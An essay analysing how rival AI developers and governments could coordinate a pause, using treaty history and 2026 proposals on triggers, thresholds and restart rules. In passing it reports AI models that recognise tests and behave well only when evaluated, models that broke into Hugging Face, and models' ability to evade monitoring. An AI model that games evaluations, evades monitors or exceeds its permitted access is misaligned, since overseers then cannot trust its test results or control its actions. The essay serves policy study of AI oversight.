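The Montreal Protocol penalized states that stayed out. It could take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, and these had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it limited. The consumption requirement prevented small users from bringing the treaty into force without large ones. American negotiators at one stage wanted a 90% threshold, which would have let Japan or the Soviet Union block the treaty alone. By January 1, 1989, the earliest date it could take effect, 29 states and the European Community had ratified it, together accounting for more than 80% of consumption.

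Countries outside the treaty could have kept making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and taken over the markets that members were giving up. So from 1990 members banned CFC imports from those countries, and from 1993 they banned CFC exports to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out could avoid the bans only by showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

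A trade ban can turn a partial agreement into a complete one. Suppose that in the example, each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 2.5 and leaves the members' payoffs unchanged.

| Members already | Outsider gets by staying out | Outsider gets by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 − 7.5 = 4.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 10 |

An outsider would still rather stay out when there are only two members, but once there are three, the other two want to join. The ban and a threshold of three members together therefore lead all five to stop, and nobody gains by waiting for others to sign first.

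The economist Scott Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol worked in much this way. South Korea, whose exporters had a lot to lose, joined in 1992. China and India, which were more like the developer whose costs are unusually high, joined in 1991 and 1992, after the members set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

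But the Montreal Protocol was an easier case than AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States a net benefit of more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country did the same, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The United States therefore wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies could also expect to sell the substitutes.

The obvious AI equivalent of the trade ban would be to deny outsiders advanced chips and cloud computing. This could work well against a company in a member country. It would be less of a threat to China, because the United States already restricts China's access to the best chips. The members could instead offer to relax those restrictions if China joined.

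### The popular-vote compact

Some American states have used a conditional commitment to try to change how the country chooses its president. Nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the candidate who wins that state. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give theirs to the candidate with the most votes nationwide instead. The promise takes effect only when the members together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

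Maryland joined first, in 2007. Virginia joined in April 2026, as Lopez (2026) reports in *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*. According to National Popular Vote (2026), the group campaigning for the compact, 18 states and the District of Columbia now belong to it. They have 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 the compact needs to take effect.

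The midterm elections in November 2026 gave Democrats, who mostly support the compact, full control of the government in five more states. *Blue tsunami may have outsized 2028 impact as left eyes Electoral College* (Gooding, 2026) describes the threshold as much more reachable as a result. Pennsylvania (19 electoral votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6) have 61 votes together. If no other state joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and at least two of the other three to reach 270. Presidential candidates compete hard for these five states under the present system, so the states have a reason to block the compact. Raw Story's *Electoral College kill switch within reach for Dems after midterm landslide* (2026) points out that some of the Democratic winners would have to make their own states less powerful.

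The compact has not affected an election in 19 years, so its members have given up nothing by signing. Even so, all 18 member states voted for the Democratic candidate in 2024. A threshold can reassure states that want a national popular vote but don't want to act alone. It gives a state that prefers the present system no reason to join. An AI pact would similarly attract companies that want a joint pause, but it could go decades without taking effect if it needed a company that doesn't want one.

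Once the compact's members hold 270 electoral votes, they decide the election whatever the other states do. An AI pact would lack this advantage, because if four developers pause, the fifth can still build the dangerous system.

Its withdrawal rule would be more useful to copy. A state can leave, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until the next president has been chosen. A state therefore can't pull out in October because it dislikes the candidate who is about to win. Developers could likewise agree to a notice period longer than a training run, so that nobody could leave and finish a new model before the others had time to respond.

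### The battleship holiday

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building expensive new battleships. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. On November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries build no new battleships for ten years and scrap 66 ships they had built, started or planned. He named the ships, including 30 American ones.

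The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty based on this proposal on February 6, 1922. It listed the battleships and battlecruisers each country could keep and capped their total tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The treaty would take effect only when all five had ratified it. France took longest to ratify it, and it took effect in August 1923. The US Navy had stopped work on its unfinished battleships within days of the signing.

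The list made the treaty's meaning unusually clear, but the negotiators still had to bargain over individual ships. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, which he counted as unfinished, while Japan insisted it was complete. Japan kept it, and in return the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two new ones. Japan also wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%, so Hughes held out for that. Japan accepted after the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

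The treaty had no inspectors and needed few, since a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could often see or hear about. The powers competed instead by building cruisers, smaller warships that the treaty limited in size but not in number. The United States, Britain and Japan didn't agree on limits for their cruiser fleets until 1930, when the five powers also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936.

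By then Germany, which the treaty didn't cover, was putting pressure on it. Germany began building a small but powerful armoured ship in 1929. France responded in 1932 by starting a fast battleship under a treaty allowance it had not yet used, and Italy began two battleships in 1934.

Japan ended the treaty by following its rules. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the smaller share, and by the 1930s they had gained influence over the government. On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice. Under the treaty, one country's notice ended it for all five. It expired on December 31, 1936, and Britain began building two battleships the next day.

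The holiday still lasted almost 15 years for the three largest navies, apart from the agreed exceptions. It succeeded partly because all three governments wanted to save money, which made their situation closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Japan also gave two years' notice before leaving, so the others had time to prepare.

An AI agreement could use a similar list, naming the data centers that must stop training and the models that companies may keep using. But if it limited only the largest training runs, companies would probably put their money into whatever it left out, such as better algorithms or many smaller runs, as navies did with cruisers. A fixed ratio could also break down, because a company or country that accepts second place when it is weak may not accept it ten years later.

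### Anthropic's offer

Three proposals from the AI debate use parts of this device, but each leaves something out.

| Proposal | Threshold | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer (June 2026) | Other developers "at or near the frontier", none of them named | None | None |
| Pledge by AI researchers (May 2026) | "Enough" researchers, number not set | None, and the length of the stop is open | None |
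| Phased slowing | No required members or minimum number | Begins with each company's next release | Others can speed up again |

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors. The company said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing, and promised research on ways for developers to check that others had stopped. If such methods existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

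This is weaker than a conditional commitment, because "we expect" is a prediction and Anthropic would break no promise by carrying on. The condition also depends on other companies' actions rather than any agreement they sign. If every developer made the same offer, each could wait for the others to stop first. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose any of these.

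Some critics doubt that Anthropic sincerely wants a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that it wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He gave a slowdown "zero chance" because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, dismissed the talk of self-improving AI as hype. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its IPO only days earlier, and in China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing.

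The offer has another problem even if Anthropic is sincere. Goldstein points out that the company's discussion never mentions China, although a global pause would be impossible without it.

Amodei's later writing is probably the best reason to doubt the June offer. In November, he called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. Better verification could make a pause feasible, but it wouldn't answer all his objections, such as that a pause would delay AI's benefits. The offer and the November statement don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can dislike a pause and still join one that everyone else accepts. But a rival would reasonably trust the offer less after November.

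Anthropic could make the offer much stronger on its own. It could publish a signed document that names the other companies, defines the training that would stop and sets a deadline for their signatures, which would give its rivals a definite offer to accept or refuse. It could also place $5 billion with a neutral third party, which it would forfeit if it broke the promise and get back if the others hadn't signed within six months. If nobody else signed, this would cost about $100 million in lost interest at a rate of 4%. The company would need legal advice first, since an accepted offer might violate antitrust law, and the pause couldn't start until the companies could verify it.

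### A pledge by researchers

Companies can't train new models without staff, so the staff could make the conditional commitment themselves. A proposal that circulated online in May 2026 would ask researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek to promise to stop working on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough of their peers promised the same. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

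The plan starts with a survey asking researchers what conditions they would accept. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each company, without naming the company, so that people could see how close the pledges were to the threshold and prepare. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

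Individuals who sign would take a larger personal risk than companies do. They could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers in the United States on a common type of work visa would then have about 60 days to find another employer. Researchers in China might face worse. The organisers would also have to confirm that each person works at one of the companies without revealing who they are to an employer. Signing therefore carries some risk even before the threshold is reached, because a leak could end someone's career.

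A threshold based only on total signatures could start a walkout at just some of the companies. Suppose seven companies have 1,000 researchers each and the walkout begins when 2,000 people have signed. All 2,000 could come from two companies, and their researchers would stop work while the other five companies carried on. Requiring signatures from, say, half the researchers at every company would prevent this, but it would let the staff of any one company block the walkout.

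Employees were worried enough to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing it didn't commit any of them to stop working. A conditional pledge to stop would show how many of them would give something up. The pledge may not remain a useful threat for long, though, because a walkout slows a company less as AI does more of its research.

### Slowing down in small steps

Rivals who won't risk a full stop might accept a small delay. In one proposal, each company would release its next frontier model two weeks later than planned, the one after that four weeks later, and so on up to a limit such as 12 weeks. If the delays add to the usual gaps between models, the first six releases would take 42 weeks longer. The companies would use the time for safety tests. If one of them broke the pattern, the others could speed up again.

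Small steps help because each developer risks little before it sees what the others do. Suppose the five developers in the example divide their pause into ten rounds. A developer that stops for one round gives up 1, and everyone gains 0.4.

1. A developer that stops alone in the first round loses 0.6, whereas one that stopped alone for the whole pause would lose 6.
2. When all five stop, each gains 1 per round. A developer that cheats for one round gains 1.6, which is 0.6 more.
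3. If the others then abandon the agreement, the cheat loses 1 for every round that remained. Cheating therefore doesn't pay while there is at least one more round to come.

In the last of ten rounds, the others can no longer respond to cheating, so everyone will expect it. Nobody then has a reason to behave well in the ninth round, and the same reasoning undermines all the earlier ones. An open-ended schedule avoids this. It is better to keep pausing as long as everyone can see who cheated and there is more than a 37.5% chance of another round each time.

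Governments have taken small matched steps before. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. The test ban treaty followed within two months.

Some evidence suggests that matching works better when people can't lower their contributions. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Kurzban and colleagues, groups sustained higher contributions when members could watch one another's contributions in real time and raise their own but not lower them. Without such a rule, small shortfalls can accumulate. If each company matched only 90% of the others' last delay, a ten-week delay would shrink to less than six weeks after five rounds.

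ABC News quotes Amodei making a similar argument about self-improving AI. He wrote that a country slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and could become much safer. A Chinese company already months behind might also lose little by waiting another two weeks, although slower American releases would give it less to copy.

This proposal counts releases, which anyone can check without inspectors because release dates are public. Its weakness is that delaying a release may not slow development, since the company can keep using the model internally. A schedule for starting large training runs would slow development more, but would be much harder to check.

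## Who calls a stop, on what evidence, and who ends it

Rivals who have promised to stop together still have to agree on when the stop begins, who can call it and when they may start again. If they choose bad rules, they could halt a useful technology for no good reason, or never stop even though they all kept their promises.

The natural place for a trigger, the event or measurement that starts a pause, is just before the technology becomes dangerous. Nobody knows where that point is for AI, and this uncertainty can also make rivals less willing to stop.

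### Known and unknown danger lines

In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which 400 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. They had climate change in mind, but the game would fit any danger that a group can avoid only by acting together. Each student received €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool ended with fewer than 150 chips, a disaster cost every member €15.

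When everyone knows that the line is at 150 chips, the students are in an assurance game, and free riding doesn't pay. If the other nine have bought 15 chips each, for a total of 135, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 or refuse and lose €15.

Other groups knew only that the line was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A group has only 100 of the cheap chips, so every chip beyond 100 costs €1. Each of these chips pays every member 5 cents and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth another 15 cents to every member. The group gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the student who buys it gains only 20 cents, so the uncertainty has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

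Of the 20 groups that knew where the line was, 18 avoided disaster. Of the 20 that didn't, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and it was still very likely for the other four. In some groups the size of the loss was also uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, but this made little difference.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a follow-up published in 2014. Groups often cooperated when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. The payoffs explain why the change was abrupt. If the range is *W* chips wide, one more €1 chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to the student who buys it, which is more than €1 only if *W* is below about 16. So students have a reason to buy enough chips if they know that the line is between 145 and 155, but not if they only know that it is between 135 and 165.

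People disagree by far more than that about where the danger line for AI is. Some researchers think today's models are nearly good enough to automate AI research, while others expect this to take more than a decade. If rivals agree only to stop "before it becomes dangerous", they will probably behave like the students with the wide range, who agreed that disaster would be terrible and then did too little to prevent it.

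One solution is to choose a line that everyone can measure, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. But in the experiment, crossing a known line automatically cost every student €15. A company that crosses an agreed limit on AI training may suffer nothing, so the parties would have to impose a penalty themselves, for example by cutting off its supply of chips. AI developers might also be able to cheat in secret, which the students couldn't do.

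### Stopping when a model fails a test

The scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 uses evidence of danger as the trigger. It has five steps.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and doesn't publish related research.
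3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training. If the industry had adopted this scheme and counted the break-in as a failed test, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had to pause work on similar models too. The pause would have been narrower than the one the 2023 open letter called for, because developers could have continued any work unrelated to the failure.

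Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. "Sufficiently" is hard to define. A pause is so disruptive that the threshold should be high, but a high threshold is more likely to miss a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold open. They also don't define which models count as similar, and a developer told to stop will have a strong incentive to argue that its own model works differently.

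In one version of the scheme, a single auditor tests every developer's models. This would be hard to maintain because auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the market. Each developer could then hire whichever auditor seemed least likely to fail its models, and auditors might keep lowering their standards to win clients. If an auditor called a pause, its client could also sue it for the lost profits.

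A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them. In a study published in 2013, researchers tested such a system on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had previously chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

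Better auditors would still have to rely on the tests. A test finds only the dangers that somebody thought to look for, and AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all and never trigger a pause.

### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a trigger that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests tracking how well a model predicts text it has never seen. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possibility. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its loss is

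*L* = −(1/*n*)(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the loss after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well.

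Pachocki argues that new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better prediction, so a drop in loss can be a warning sign even when nobody knows what the capabilities will be. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (another name for loss) falls to around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and don't cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

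A limit on loss could work better than a limit on computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that one commenter from the evaluator METR pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss would catch those gains.

The measure also shows how little time might pass before developers reach a limit. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, developers would reach a limit set 0.02 below the current best model's loss in about seven weeks, compared with about 11 months at the old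 rate.

Companies can't directly compare their published loss figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1.4 on the same word. The one that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.7 per token, and the one that splits it into three averages 0.47, although both predicted the word equally well. An outside body could correct for this by testing every model on the same text and measuring the loss per character.

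In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

- Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and yet scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A falling limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
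- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

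The AI Futures Project raised some of the same problems two days earlier. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming, a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since −ln *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but catching subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

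Larsen and colleagues worry more about research done while the limit holds. Companies would keep inventing better training methods without using them, building up a stock of unused progress called an overhang. Spies could steal it, and a company that broke the limit could use it to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They also think it is plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers. That AI could then build its successors despite the limit.

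Even so, Larsen and colleagues would like companies to adopt the limit, because a flawed standard can improve over time and might lead to a better one. Pachocki doesn't say who would judge compliance, so they add that a reasonable third party should. Alongside loss, Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would make the limit harder to game, but developers would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

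### A wait before each new model goes to work

Under Amodei's proposal, a company that finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This wait would apply without anyone having to determine the point at which models become dangerous. A government agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants the rule written into law as a speed limit, to prevent AI from building its own successors without human understanding. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

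The rule still needs a definition of a finished model, because training produces many intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has worked out a detailed design:

- A developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short code that identifies its exact weights. The waiting period starts on that day, and until it ends the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.
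- The wait starts at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.
- It applies to any family of models with a checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty.
- In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

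The design lets developers keep training a model during its waiting period. Blocking that would create an overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the rule's effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Lifland gets similar results, estimating that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and both analyses use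 the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first essay sounded to him like slowing to 50, and the 14-day wait like slowing to 85, when he thinks the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair if the edge is close and only stopping will reveal it, but less fair if the wait lets researchers notice problems they would otherwise have missed, although 14 days isn't much time for that.

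Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring the company to release the model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. This would make the wait more informative, because millions of users would find faults that the company's own testers had missed. But a public release would also give attackers any model that can help them attack computer networks, so the company would need to complete its misuse tests first.

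### Five voters and two errors

Most of these triggers require a person or body to judge whether to stop, and whoever decides can err by stopping needlessly or by failing to stop when they should. Suppose five governments vote on whether to halt AI development. Each recognises danger 80% of the time when AI is dangerous, and wrongly sees danger 20% of the time when it isn't. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, that a needless stop does 5 units of harm, and that failing to stop dangerous AI does either 100 or 1,000.

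| Votes needed to stop | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of stopping when there is none | Average cost if a miss costs 100 | Average cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 6.7 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7% | 2.7 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 67% | 3.0 | 3.1 |

If missing a danger means a loss of 100, the five governments do best to stop when a simple majority of them see danger. If the loss is 1,000, they do better to stop when any two see it, even though that rule gives a false alarm about a quarter of the time. Requiring all five to agree is the worst rule in both cases.

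But a unanimity rule can make stopping easier. If development stops unless all five governments agree to continue, any one of them can halt it, which gives the results in the bottom row. The default therefore matters as much as the number of votes required.

The table makes majority voting look better than it is, because it assumes that the governments make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on one auditor whose reports are right 80% of the time, they will miss a real danger 20% of the time under every voting rule. Governments also vote according to their interests, so one that is about to take the lead in AI will need more convincing than one that is falling behind.

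Expert bodies may judge the evidence better and can act faster, but governments rarely let experts give them orders. The head of the World Health Organization can declare a health emergency without a vote, but states are free to ignore the recommendations that follow. The members of the Montreal Protocol listen to expert panels, but only the members vote. National regulators have more power. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements when the science of measuring these risks is so immature.

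Once an automatic rule is in place, there is nobody to lobby about when to apply it. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, halt it again if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Nobody had to decide whether the panic was justified, and a mistaken halt would have delayed trading by only 15 minutes.

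China fared worse with a similar rule, which its regulators introduced in January 2016. The rule called for a short halt after a 5% fall and a full close after 7%. It closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended it that week. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the rule could lock them in. AI developers could also rush to act before a training limit took effect. A company that expects a stop has a reason to start its largest training run early, especially if the rule lets it finish work already under way.

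### When silence means yes

Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, found the safety evidence thin and kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug stayed off the American market only because she was unusually persistent. By the end of 1961 doctors in Europe had linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the law the next year, so a company now has to wait until the agency approves its drug.

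The law on seabed mining still has a default of the older kind. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Industrialised countries worried that opponents could block mining by never finishing the rules for it, so a 1994 agreement included a "two-year rule". If a state says that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining licence, the authority's 36-member council has two years to complete the regulations. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and can approve it provisionally.

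A second default also favours the miners. When the authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the council's voting groups. If the council does not decide within a set time, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked the two-year rule for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wanted to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any regulations. The council declared that nobody should mine commercially until it had finished the regulations, but governments disagreed about what the authority would have to do if an application arrived. The authority still had no mining regulations after its July 2025 meetings. By then 37 states wanted a moratorium or a precautionary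 pause, and no company had obtained a mining licence through the rule.

The default hasn't forced mining to begin, but it means opponents may need two-thirds of the council to reject a plan that the commission recommends. Otherwise, supporters of mining would have to assemble a majority for new regulations. In April 2025 The Metals Company bypassed the authority and applied to the United States, which has never joined the law of the sea convention and has its own law on seabed mining. The company would probably have done so sooner if the default had favoured stopping.

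An AI agreement could easily end up with a default like the seabed's by accident. Suppose a new agency has 60 days to review each large training run, and the run may start if the agency doesn't respond. A developer could then gain by sending the agency more evidence than it can read in that time. If the run has to wait for approval instead, the developer will try to make the evidence clear, but a hostile or underfunded agency could stop the whole industry by doing nothing.

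### How a pause ends

Deciding when a pause is over raises the same problem. A fixed end date is the simplest arrangement. Companies can plan around it, and a party that fears a permanent ban knows it isn't signing one. But the danger may be just as great on that date, and rivals can spend the pause buying chips and preparing to race as soon as it ends.

If a pause requires regular renewal votes, the parties can review the evidence before each vote, but the pause ends unless they agree to extend it. From 1981 the US Congress banned oil drilling off parts of the American coast in its annual spending bills. It renewed and expanded the ban for more than 25 years, then let it lapse in 2008, after petrol had risen above $4 a gallon. A pause on AI could similarly end when the commercial rewards for restarting are greatest, whatever the state of safety research. Renewal could also fail in years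 without that pressure. If the United States and China each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to each annual renewal, the chance of five renewals in a row would be only 35%.

Safety conditions tie the restart to the reason for stopping. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had adopted a new process for reviewing such experiments. That condition was easier to meet than proof that a superintelligence would be safe, because officials only had to write a procedure. If the parties can't agree that the evidence of safety is good enough, the stop continues.

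The main plans for a long stop in AI differ on these questions. Under the November 2025 draft agreement against premature superintelligence, a coalition led by the United States and China would keep the limits until AI could advance without catastrophic risk. In practice, the two governments would have to agree that this condition had been met, because either could wreck the arrangement by leaving. A deadlock would favour whichever government wanted to keep the limits.

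Plan A, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction, also depends on the American and Chinese governments. Because it sets a restart date of 2040, a deadlock then would favour the government that wanted to go ahead. The right date is also easier to choose in a scenario than in a treaty, since negotiators in 2029 could not know how much safety researchers would learn in the next 11 years.

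The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much shorter stop. Governments would agree beforehand on a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. A panel of politically neutral experts would judge when developers had crossed it. The United States would then halt frontier development for about a month while countries negotiated treaties at a global convention on what should happen next.

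This gives experts the decision that rivals would find hardest to make together, and a month is short enough for a leader to risk. But a month is very little time to write treaties. The 1945 San Francisco conference took two months to finish the United Nations Charter, even though the major powers had drafted much of it the year before. If development resumed after a month whether or not the delegates had finished, a government that disliked the likely result could simply stall until then.

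### Restarting in a worse position

The policy writer Anton Leicht supports preparing ways to slow AI down but thinks a full pause would be a mistake. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. By then, rivals outside the agreement may have caught up. Companies may have accumulated chips and training methods, so that progress jumps when the limits are lifted. The public, having lived through a pause without a disaster, may also be less willing to accept another.

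The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also warned that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since people alive today will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds it is often best to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This argument supports calling a stop late and keeping it short. It carries less weight with anyone who also counts the many future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

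Larsen and colleagues answer part of Leicht's objection. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in 24 months without a pause. Developers pause training for 12 months, but researchers keep improving their methods at half the usual speed, and companies apply all the improvements as soon as the pause ends. They then have 18 months of progress left, so they reach the dangerous level after 30 months. The pause has delayed it by six months, half the pause's length. It has also compressed six months of progress into the first weeks after the restart, when safety researchers would have the least time to study each model.

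If the parties also stopped research on training methods, the same pause would gain the full 12 months, though research is harder to monitor than large training runs. They could also lift the limits in steps, with a waiting period after each new model, so that companies released the overhang gradually. Neither measure would stop an outsider from catching up. To guard against that, a pause needs either wide membership or a short duration.

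Leicht's alternative would combine three measures in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. Most could start gently and tighten later, which avoids a sudden restart. But Leicht admits that most ways of pacing are almost unworkable today. He also expects that if nobody has prepared a better option, frightened politicians will do something cruder, perhaps shutting down a lab or two. That could produce the kind of pause most likely to leave everyone worse off when it ends.

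### The pause that never ends

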